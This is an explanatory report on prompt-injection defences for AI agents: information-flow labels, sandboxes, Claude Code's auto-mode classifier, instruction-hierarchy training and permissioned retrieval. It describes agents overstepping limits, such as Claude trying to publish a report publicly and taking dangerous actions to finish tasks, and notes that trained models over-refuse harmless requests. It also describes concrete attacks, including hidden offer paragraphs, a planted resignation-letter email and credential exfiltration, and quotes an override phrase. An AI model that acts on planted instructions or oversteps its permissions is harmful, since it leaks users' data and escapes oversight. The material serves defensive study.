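Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, makes a different compromise. Its planning model works one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, and can see most tool results. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, the software hides the data in a variable. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer questions about it. It can also open the variable, but then the context takes on the stricter label and the checks block more of what the model tries to do next.

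The planning model can sometimes get the information it needs without reading any untrusted prose. For example, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A quarantined model reads the emails and stores its answer, which can only be yes or no, in a variable. The planning model reads that answer, which is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the date, time and participants into a second variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading it.

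FIDES includes the type of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source and still reject free text. A company could use this to ask whether an offer meets its payment terms. Alder's hidden paragraph could make the quarantined model answer falsely, but it could influence the plan only through that one answer.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

The table gives Costa and colleagues' results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The percentages are the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack. The last column gives the number of attacks that succeeded in a separate test.

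| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Hiding data in variables prevented most of the attacks. The checks also stopped the remaining 21, which had succeeded against hiding alone because the planning model could open a variable and follow instructions it found there.

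FIDES reduces an agent's usefulness more than the paper's main claim suggests. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent, but their basic agent has the same checks. When each setting is given equal weight, FIDES with checks completed 50 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for the unprotected agent. A better model reduces the loss. Switching to OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES from 41 to 68 percent on the travel tasks, because o1 made better use of the variables. Both models are old, so a current one would probably do better.

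Better models can't recover every task lost to the checks. In banking and Slack, more than 40 percent of the tasks depend on what the agent reads, compared with 10 percent or less in the other two settings. In many banking tasks, the agent has to open a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. Once the agent has read the file, the checks block the payment, as they should if anyone could have altered the file.

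The zeros in the last column also need some qualification. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. The researchers removed them after a manual review, in which they discounted blocked calls, actions that the policy allowed, and planted text that changed only the wording of a message. They had also labelled a field untrusted whenever one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gave FIDES nearly perfect labels for the test, but a company can't label its data this way because it doesn't know which fields future attackers will use.

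### Counting approvals instead of tasks

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, argues that such comparisons are unfair to the checks. A careful company would have a person approve every action with consequences that an unprotected agent takes, so the researchers counted approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Labels reduced this to 32 with no loss of completed tasks, because the agent had to ask only when an action failed a check. FIDES needed 19.

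Kolluri and colleagues also built an agent called PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. Its planning model has access to the policies, so it can look for a plan the checks will allow. Without any approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 percent of the tasks, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 24.3 percent for the ordinary agent.

PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a text, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But endorsing a text is risky when the user can't see everything in it. A buyer who looks at the prices in Alder's offer and endorses it would also endorse the white paragraph. The assistant could then treat Alder's instructions as the company's own.

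The researchers report no successful attacks on AgentDojo, partly because they assume that a person would notice and refuse a harmful request. Testers in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment mostly failed to do so. Kolluri and colleagues recommend that each request show the labels and the source of the data, but they leave the design of the request screen to future work. With fewer requests, users should at least give each one more attention.

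### Who writes the labels and the rules

Someone has to choose each label. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed fully specifies how to assign these initial labels. They warn that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

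The contract archive is a fairly easy case because each contract names its parties. Labels become awkward when the assistant combines contracts. If it computes the average price of a bracket from ten suppliers' contracts, only the company appears on all ten lists of readers, so the buyer can't quote the average to Alder in a negotiation, though he might have good reason to. Someone must have the authority to declassify the average, which means giving it a less restrictive label.

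Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of PRUDENTIA because the right decision depends so much on the situation. They prefer to ask a person about each message. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) automate more of the decision with a system called FLOWSEAL. Its code intercepts everything the agent writes or shares and applies the labels. To check whether a draft reveals a protected record, the code calls a separate model that is given the records and the draft but none of the conversation.

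The researchers tested FLOWSEAL against outsiders who try to get private facts from someone's assistant. In one attack, an outsider creates a shared page with a section for the assistant to fill in. The assistant treats this as ordinary teamwork and never applies its privacy instructions. A supplier could do the same with a spreadsheet that has an empty column headed "current price". FLOWSEAL reduced leaks in the shared-page attack from 52.2 to 0.5 percent. It completed 72.4 percent of the legitimate tasks, against 75.9 percent for the best of the other defences. The tests excluded prompt injection, however, and an attacker might still fool the separate model.

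Policies also take expert work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* points out that no method derives them automatically. Its agents operate ordinary desktop programs, where so many situations are possible that the researchers left out CaMeL's security policies.

Summers and colleagues would reduce the work by putting the rules in the database, where an administrator writes each rule once and it applies to every agent. For example, a rule can remove any result based on fewer than three people's records before a member of the public sees it. In early tests, enforcing such a rule added almost no delay to most queries. This approach would suit the contract archive, but it doesn't yet cover what an agent does with the data once it has left the database.

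Even correct rules can miss a leak when they check one action at a time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, warns that individually permitted flows may together reveal a secret. Suppose the company lets the assistant share any average price that covers at least three suppliers. Alder could ask for the average of all ten suppliers, and later for the average of the nine without Birch. Each answer obeys the rule, but Alder can calculate Birch's price from the two averages.

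### False content that breaks no rule

A permitted message can still be wrong. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of three emails, one of which contains an instruction for the quarantined model to leave the summary empty. The agent sends the empty summary to the right person without violating any policy. Alder could get a false price into the assistant's comparison in the same way. CaMeL's stated goals exclude stopping attacks that only change text.

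False data can also cause harmful actions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested attacks that disguise false data as trusted data. The attacks succeeded in 49.1 percent of attempts against an undefended agent, 25.0 percent against CaMeL without policies, and 23.1 percent against CaMeL with its normal policies. They think more detailed policies could stop these attacks, but such policies are difficult to write for agents with many tools.

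A company can make a policy stricter by requiring trusted arguments as well as a trusted decision. This would protect payments, because the account number would have to come from the company's own records. But it would also stop the assistant from using anything in a supplier's offer when it writes to that supplier, which would make negotiation almost impossible.

### Attackers who know the defence

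AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and most were written before the defences it is now used to test. They have also become less effective against good models. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a fixed attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore weaker evidence that a defence works than it was in 2024, and a real attacker would adapt the text to the target system.

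Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules for each task and can relax them as the agent learns more. The researchers tried to persuade that model to permit a harmful action by describing it as a routine step that someone had already approved. Standard attacks succeeded in 25.8 percent of cases without Progent and 4.2 percent with it. The adapted attack did no better, succeeding in 2.6 percent.

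This is encouraging but weak evidence. The test used one small model, eight tasks in each of three settings, and one style of attack. The researchers suspect that the attack's polite wording also made the agent less likely to follow it. They work for a company that builds security tools on this principle, and their results had not been peer-reviewed. They also report that, with the protection, the share of tasks completed under the standard attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 percent and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls.

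There was no known standard, independent test of CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems under adaptive attack. There is still good reason to expect them to do better than filters, because an attacker who has fooled the model must also find a harmful action that the rules allow, and rewording the attack doesn't change the rules. The attacker would have a better chance looking for a missing label or a careless policy.

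### Anthropic's boundaries around the agent

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes a coarser form of control. Anthropic uses the agent's environment to limit what it can reach, rather than labelling each piece of data. Like OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, these limits apply whatever the model decides to do. Anthropic turned to them partly because users had approved about 93 percent of the permission requests from Claude Code, its coding agent, and had become less attentive as they saw more requests.

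The boundaries differ with the product and its users:

- On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files.
- Claude Code works on a programmer's computer inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces. It may read files, but it may write only in the project's folder, and it has no network access by default. The sandbox reduced permission requests by 84 percent.
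- Claude Cowork is for office workers, who often can't judge whether a command is safe. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that sees only the folders the user has chosen. A network proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through, allows connections only to approved addresses.

Cowork also keeps the user's passwords and keys in the host computer's store, outside the virtual machine. The virtual machine gets a token with limited rights for one session, and the token can be cancelled without affecting the user's account. If a planted instruction tells Claude to send the user's passwords to a stranger, the code it runs in the virtual machine can't find them.

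An internal exercise in February 2026 shows why Anthropic doesn't let the model decide where data may go. A researcher posing as an attacker emailed an employee a prompt and asked him to run it in Claude Code. The instructions looked routine but included a setup step to read the file with the employee's keys for Amazon's cloud service, encode the keys and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. When the team repeated it 25 times, Claude sent out the keys 24 times.

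The figure comes from one prompt, so it doesn't measure how often Claude would fall for others. But other prompts could work for the same reason. Anthropic trains Claude to do what its user wants, and here the user himself had given the instruction. A classifier looking for commands from outsiders would have found nothing unusual either. Anthropic says that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same, and that only the environment could have prevented the leak, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the file out of Claude's reach.

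The exercise also exposes a gap in some forms of information-flow control. CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request as trusted, so the check on the decision would have passed. The check on readers would have stopped the transfer if the credentials' label excluded outsiders. But Kolluri and colleagues let a message leave if it passes either check, reasoning that a trusted user may share anything. Their policy would have let the credentials out. A company that worries that its employees could be tricked should require both checks for its most sensitive data.

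Anthropic has made mistakes in building these boundaries. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Cowork's proxy also let files leave through an address that Anthropic had approved. The failures were in parts Anthropic had written itself rather than in established components such as the virtual machine software. Cowork's virtual machine also prevented companies' security software from monitoring the agent, so administrators had to rely on logs they retrieved afterwards.

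This kind of boundary would protect the purchasing company's passwords well, but it would protect supplier prices less well. If the proxy lets the assistant write to Alder, it will pass both an email that asks for a discount and one that reveals what Birch charges. To allow the first but prevent the second, the company needs labels on the data or a model it can trust to leave the price out.

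## The case for relying on trained resistance and automatic checks

Proponents of a third position would let an agent read private data, read untrusted content and contact the outside world, once its developer has trained the model to ignore planted instructions and a second model checks its actions. They accept that some risk remains, but conclude that it is lower than under the usual safeguard, in which a person approves each action. Cat Wu, of Anthropic's Claude Code team, told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that the risks of prompt injection and data theft are "far lower than the average human reviewer".

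They also think the benefits are large. The purchasing assistant would keep its archive, browser and mailbox, and could negotiate with suppliers all night. Some programmers already work this way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who let a second model approve Claude Code's actions produce about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Anthropic sells Claude Code, however, and the customers who chose the feature may have been more productive anyway.

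### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI's main training method teaches a model whose instructions to prioritize. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full system privileges. It ranked the developer's system message highest, the user's messages below it, and tool results, such as web pages, lowest.

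A lower-ranked instruction can be aligned or misaligned with those above it. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars, a customer's request to speak Spanish is aligned, and the model should comply. A request to sell a car for one dollar is misaligned, and so is a request for a physics lesson, because it has nothing to do with selling cars. The model should ignore misaligned instructions, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

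Wallace and colleagues generated training examples of aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They also trained an attacking model to write instructions that confused the original model, and hid these instructions in search results.

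The resulting version of GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted more attacks than a version without this training, including kinds of attack that the researchers left out of the examples. Describing the ranking in the system prompt was much less effective. However, the trained model refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's current ranking, which has four levels: system, developer, user and tool. They also state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. Then

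Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should choose a response from the set that remains after the last level. If the developer of the purchasing assistant has forbidden it to give contract prices to outsiders, putting a competitor's price in a web address would break that ban, so the assistant should ignore the hidden paragraph in the offer. But if the developer forgot the ban, the assistant could write the comparison and open the page without breaking any instruction, and the rule, taken literally, would require it to do both.

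Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by treating every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned. This rule causes trouble when a buyer forwards an offer and asks the assistant to follow the ordering steps on page two. The researchers listed the rule among the things to refine.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. A short Python script scored each answer, because a model acting as judge can make mistakes that the trained model learns to exploit. They kept the tasks easy, such as never revealing a certain PIN, so that a failure would mean the model had followed the wrong instruction, not that the task was too hard. To discourage blanket refusals, they included tasks in which the password wasn't confidential and a refusal counted as a failure.

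In OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), an attacking model wrote the conflicting instructions used in training. It could try several versions on the current model and revise them based on which ones worked, so the attacks became harder as the model improved. The average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. The trained model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71 to 66 percent, and a user preference score also fell, although the paper lists both declines under the heading "No capability regressions".

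### Training a preference against injected commands

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, thought that earlier training gave models only half of the lesson. It showed a model an input x containing an injected command, together with the secure answer y_w, which responds to the user and ignores the command. Training then minimised

−log p(y_w | x),

which makes the secure answer more probable. It never showed the model the insecure answer y_l, which obeys the command. An image classifier with ten categories can manage without that, because raising the probability of one category lowers the others. A language model has so many possible answers that the secure one can become more likely while the insecure one stays likely too.

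SecAlign therefore trains on all three texts. It uses direct preference optimisation, a method that developers also use to teach models which of two answers people prefer. The quantity to minimise is

−log σ( β log [p(y_w | x) / p₀(y_w | x)] − β log [p(y_l | x) / p₀(y_l | x)] ),

where p₀ is the model's probability before this training, β is a constant that sets how much a given change counts, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the secure answer gains probability relative to the insecure one.

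For the purchasing assistant, x would be the buyer's request and the offer with its hidden paragraph. The secure answer would be the comparison, and the insecure one would be the request to the supplier's web page. Whoever inserted the command knows which answer obeys it, so a developer can produce many such examples automatically, without anyone having to judge which answer is better.

Chen and colleagues trained models on only two simple kinds of attack. One adds a command to the data, and the other puts a fake answer to the user's request before the command, so that the command looks like the start of a new task. The trained models also resisted more sophisticated attacks, though *May I have your Attention* (2025) later presented ways to break defences of this type. The method depends on software that marks which text is data and removes any imitations of those marks from that text.

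More recent work combines preference training with ranked instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and treats violations of the highest-ranked instructions as more serious. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes pairs of conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each instruction to produce the two answers.

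Even when one of these methods works, the buyer may not find out about the attack. If the model answers as if the hidden paragraph weren't there, he gets a good comparison but doesn't learn that one of his suppliers tried to steal a price.

### Training on attacks as they appear

A model trained once will eventually meet attacks that its developer didn't think of. To keep up with new attacks, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

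The attacking model writes a malicious text and sends it to a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response. The attacking model revises and retests the text several times before submitting a final version. Because others can't see the agent's full reasoning, OpenAI hopes to find serious attacks before outsiders do. OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent on the successful attacks and uses them to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

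In one attack found this way, a malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email while working on the request and sent the letter. OpenAI says its attacker can direct harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps, and has found strategies that did not appear in its human testing or in outside reports.

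The method gives OpenAI a head start only on attacks that its own attacker can find. OpenAI expects the contest to continue for years and thinks prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like online scams.

### The comparison with fraud

OpenAI developed that comparison in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). It found that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into breaking security rules. Its example is an email that reads like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. Among ordinary tasks, the email says that the reader's assistant is fully authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". Outside researchers reported the attack in 2025, and it worked half the time in testing.

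A filter can look for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but this email contains none. The filter would have to detect that the email's account of the meeting is false, often without any information about what happened there. Alder could exploit the same weakness by claiming in its offer that the buyer agreed last week to share current bracket prices for a "benchmark check".

Companies already let customer service staff issue refunds, even though some customers will lie to get them. Employers train staff to recognise these lies, expect some to succeed anyway, and use software to cap the refund amount. OpenAI recommends treating AI agents the same way. In *Understanding prompt injections*, OpenAI also compares prompt injection with phishing and advises users to give an agent only the access its task requires.

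The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading, and it does fail in at least one way. A fraudster who has deceived one clerk must start again with the next, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so wording that works on one company's agent may work on thousands. But OpenAI can also retrain the model and update all the copies at once, which no employer can do with its clerks.

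The comparison also only partly supports relying on training, because the refund cap protects the employer even when the clerk believes a lie. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person, but adds that using one isn't always feasible or worth the cost.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, approves Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan in a terminal or VS Code, unless an organisation or user has chosen otherwise. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law are an exception.

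The software first applies any rules the user or an administrator has written. It then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project's folder. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and network requests. The classifier therefore does little to limit what Claude reads, and mainly checks what Claude does next.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and Claude's tool calls apart from simple lookups. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude might otherwise talk the classifier into approving something by claiming that the user had already agreed, and that a planted instruction might fool both models if both could read it. Suppose a file tells Claude to send the project's passwords to an outside address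 "for validation". The classifier sees the attempt to send them but not the file, and it can tell from the user's messages that the user never asked for it.

A separate check scans incoming files and web pages before Claude reads them. If any text looks like an attack, the check adds a warning and passes the text on to Claude. An attacker has to get past this check, persuade Claude, and produce an action that the classifier considers safe.

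By default, the classifier trusts the folder Claude is working in and the code repositories already connected to it. The actions it blocks include:

- sending sensitive data to an outside address;
- putting sensitive details in a message when the user didn't authorise them for that recipient;
- downloading code from the internet and running it straight away;
- displaying a working password or access key, or weakening a security test;
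- deleting cloud storage in bulk, or changing a live system.

When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions again. If nobody is there to ask, the action doesn't run. A user can clear some blocks by naming the exact action and what makes it dangerous. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve data exfiltration, so the user must leave auto mode to allow such a command, or run it themselves.

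These rules also catch leaks that no attacker caused. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it and asked the user what to do.

Keeping tool results from the classifier makes some leaks of confidential data harder to detect. If the purchasing assistant used a similar system and tried to open a strange web page with "4.10" in the address, the classifier could detect that the buyer hadn't asked for it. An email to Alder containing that number would be harder to judge because the buyer did ask for the email, and without access to Birch's contract, the classifier may not be able to tell that 4.10 is Birch's price rather than a counteroffer.

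Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' normal work, and allowed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions when it went too far to finish a task. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. Anthropic calls the classifier a clear improvement for people who had turned off approvals, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who was checking every action carefully.

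### Approval fatigue

Few users seem to check that carefully. Their attention fades as the requests pile up, a problem security writers call approval fatigue. By August 2026, users of Claude Code were approving 97 percent of its requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they do say no when a question seems worth their time.

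Many users also avoid approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of those who ran Claude Code in a terminal had written rules to approve certain shell commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let nearly anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. These users are choosing between auto mode and hardly any checks.

Anthropic's study compared human approval with auto mode. Only 13.6 percent of the 1,053 human testers refused a dangerous command. Anthropic paid a research vendor to recruit professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but didn't know which behaviour was being studied. Each tester saw one planted command, and approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

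The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and the testers refused only 6 that auto mode let through. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, whereas auto mode's rate stayed the same.

This is good evidence that routine clicking offers little protection. It is weaker evidence about careful reviewers, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test could hurt them. Anthropic, which has an interest in the outcome, also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their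 own mode, and a model graded the harm.

The remaining 11 percent amounts to 116 dangerous commands that auto mode would have run without asking anyone. This figure doesn't measure the chance that a given session ends badly, because Claude rarely attempts such commands, or the chance that a prompt injection succeeds, because the attacker must first get past Claude's training. In Anthropic's separate test of planted instructions, none of the 720 attempts got past both the training and the classifier. Still, a company can't use the 11 percent to calculate its own risk, since a determined supplier would look for the kind of action that the classifier misses.

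### Defences that work most of the time

The people who build these defences describe them as probabilistic. Wu said that claiming auto mode catches everything would be "way too strong". Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Wallace and colleagues thought their trained models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. In *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, Willison relayed the conclusion of an early outside tester of OpenAI's method that system instructions were "still not a security boundary".

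Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode beats constant human approval, but he describes an attack that he doubts any version could stop. A third-party package includes a note saying that anyone running its tests must first fetch some files with a certain command. The command downloads a second package, which steals all the data it can reach. Claude and the classifier could mistake this for ordinary setup. Willison also notes that the leading models have become good at getting through firewalls when they think their instructions come from a credible source, so he wants to work harder on productive ways of running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

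Anthropic and OpenAI don't rely on trained resistance alone either. In Claude Code, a rule that denies an action takes effect before the action reaches the classifier. Anthropic recommends such a rule to anyone who needs a hard guarantee, because a limit that the user states only in conversation can disappear when the software shortens a long context. Anthropic also combines auto mode with sandboxes, and can add a password to an outgoing request without letting Claude read the password. OpenAI has Lockdown Mode and a feature, Safe Url, that tries to detect when ChatGPT is about to send something from the conversation to a third party. If Safe Url detects such a transfer, it either blocks it or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

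This position therefore differs from the stricter ones mainly in emphasis, and the difference matters most for actions that nobody anticipated. If the purchasing assistant tries to contact a new supplier's website, a strict system blocks the request until someone adds the address to a list. Auto mode lets a model decide immediately, which spares the buyer a delay but gives the website's owner a chance to fool the model.

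## Two views on training models with confidential data

Limits on an agent's tools don't protect secrets that a model learned in training, because it can reveal them in an ordinary answer. The purchasing company therefore has to decide separately whether to train the model on its negotiation records. Some specialists would keep all confidential data out of training and have the model fetch documents that the current user is allowed to read. Others would train on the data but either restrict who can query the model or use a training method that limits what it can reveal about any one record.

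### Why the records should stay out of the weights

Suppose the company lets its bracket buyers read only bracket contracts and its steel buyers read only steel contracts. The file server can enforce that division, but a model fine-tuned on both sets can't, because its weights have no access permissions. The company can tell the model to check who is asking, but a buyer then only has to persuade the model to reveal the other contracts.

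Records are also hard to delete from a model's weights. If Birch ends its contract and asks the company to destroy its records, the company must go back to a version of the model that was not trained on them and repeat the fine-tuning without them to be certain they are gone. It must also find and delete every backup of the later weights. Anyone who steals a backup gets whatever records the weights retain, and can query the model indefinitely without leaving a log.

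Retrieval has advantages even when nobody is attacking. The archive holds today's price, the assistant can name the contract a figure came from, and the log records which buyer opened which document. A fine-tuned model may give an old price, and it can't reliably identify the figure's source.

Intelligence agencies face the same choice with more at stake. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how they divide secrets into compartments and let each analyst read only what the job requires. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant knows all of an agency's secrets. An analyst who works on Iraq could ask it for the real names of agents in Asia. Raymond now runs Unstructured, which prepares files for retrieval systems, so he has a commercial reason to favour such systems. Emily Harding,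 another former CIA analyst, now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, sees a danger in a model that has taken in too much, but also thinks one that has taken in too little can't do its job.

Extraction tests recover only part of a model's training text, so German goes too far in writing that the right prompts could reveal any confidential file used in training. But because a company can't know in advance which part an attacker will recover, a cautious one will treat every training record as exposed.

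### Retrieval that checks permissions

In a permission-checked retrieval system, the software stores each contract's embeddings with a list of the people or groups who may read it. When a buyer asks a question, the software looks up the buyer's groups, searches only the passages those groups may read, and copies the best matches into the context. The model doesn't choose which passages are allowed and never receives a forbidden one, so no prompt can make it repeat one.

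Some systems search the whole index and only then discard the passages the user isn't allowed to read. A steel buyer who asks about brackets may then get an empty answer, even though a less closely matching document he is allowed to read would have helped him. If the system says it has withheld some results, he also learns that matching documents exist.

The software also has to search with the buyer's identity. If the assistant logs in to the archive under a single account that can read everything, the archive will approve any search, which is the same problem Hardy's compiler had. When a buyer moves from steel to brackets, the permissions in the index have to change as soon as those on the file server do. Any summaries or notes the assistant made from steel contracts need the same restrictions as the contracts themselves.

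Lahjouji and Colaco distinguish several ways to write the permissions. A company can grant access by role, so that every bracket buyer gets the same documents, or by attributes of the person and the document, such as office and region. It can also grant access by purpose, so that a buyer could open Birch's contract to renew it but not while writing to Alder. Role-based rules would allow both, so Birch's price could end up in an email to Alder, its competitor.

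German describes a system of this kind for the Iraq analyst. When she asks for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf, the software finds recent reports in a library limited to her work, and a commercial model on secure servers uses them to write the answer. Such systems often erase the question and the answer when the session ends. If she asks about China, the model can't draw on classified reports about it, because her library contains none and the model never trained on any.

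All of this depends on correct labels, and the US military has trouble producing them. In August 2026, the Air Force asked companies for help with its classification process, in which hundreds of officials use outdated programs. The service admitted in its notice that error rates were high and overclassification was frequent, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Too high a label hides a report from analysts who need it, and too low a label exposes it to people who shouldn't see it. The October memo orders a limited automated system within 180 days. Wrong labels would also spoil a training set, and a model that has already trained on a mislabeled report keeps what it learned. In a library, an official can correct the label, and the next search will use the corrected one.

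### When users draw out the retrieved text

Critics of retrieval point out that a model can also reveal text from its context. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models to repeat the passages that the software had just retrieved for them. Open models from several developers copied the text word for word, and larger models did so more readily. The researchers then randomly picked 25 customised versions of ChatGPT whose builders had uploaded documents, and got all of them to leak text from those documents with no more than two queries each. In a further test, 100 queries recovered 41 percent of a 77,000-word book verbatim.

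Those models are old, and a developer can train a current one to refuse such requests, or can filter out answers that copy long passages. But an answer can reveal a confidential fact, such as a price, without copying the text. *Silent Leaks* (2025) showed that an attacker could collect much of the knowledge in a document store by asking questions that each looked harmless, using earlier answers to help choose each new topic.

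These results are a serious warning to companies that give the model a document and expect it to reveal only some of it. Someone who builds a customised chatbot does this if he uploads his price calculations so that it can quote prices to customers. The results are much weaker evidence against permission-checked retrieval, because a bracket buyer who extracts every passage in his context gets only documents he could have opened himself. The supplier help page would be safe for the same reason if its index held only invoicing instructions.

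Permission checks leave two other dangers. A planted instruction can make the assistant send a buyer's documents to someone else, which separation and information-flow control address. The assistant also makes careless permissions easier to exploit. If a salary list is in a forgotten folder that all staff can read, few people would come across it themselves, but the assistant's search by meaning will find it for anyone who asks what their manager earns.

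### An adapter for each permission group

A company that wants a model to absorb its records, rather than look them up, can train a separate small addition to the model for each group of readers. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Training leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to them. If W is one of the model's large tables of weights, the adapted model uses

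W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that is about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the two together hold 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. The company can therefore afford to store one adapter for brackets and another for steel.

Ordinary code checks who has logged in and loads the adapter for that group. The original weights weren't trained on any contracts, so a steel buyer can't extract bracket prices from his model, however he words the prompt. Suppliers on the help page get the original model with no adapter. *AdapterSwap* (2024) uses the same arrangement for deletion. To be certain of removing Birch's emails, the company retrains the one adapter trained on them and leaves the others unchanged.

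A senior buyer who is allowed to read both sets of records needs both adapters. *Permissioned LLMs* (2025) describes two ways to provide this access. The software can merge the separate adapters when the buyer logs in, or the company can train another adapter on the combined records. Merging takes less compute, but separately trained adapters can interfere with each other. Training an adapter for every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten compartments can form 1,024 combinations.

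Adapters suit an organisation with a few large groups whose permissions seldom change. They can't enforce a separate list of readers for each document, as an index can, and anyone in a group can try to extract everything its adapter has learned. They also depend on correct labels. If someone files a steel contract under brackets, the bracket adapter learns it, and the organisation has to notice the mistake and retrain the adapter.

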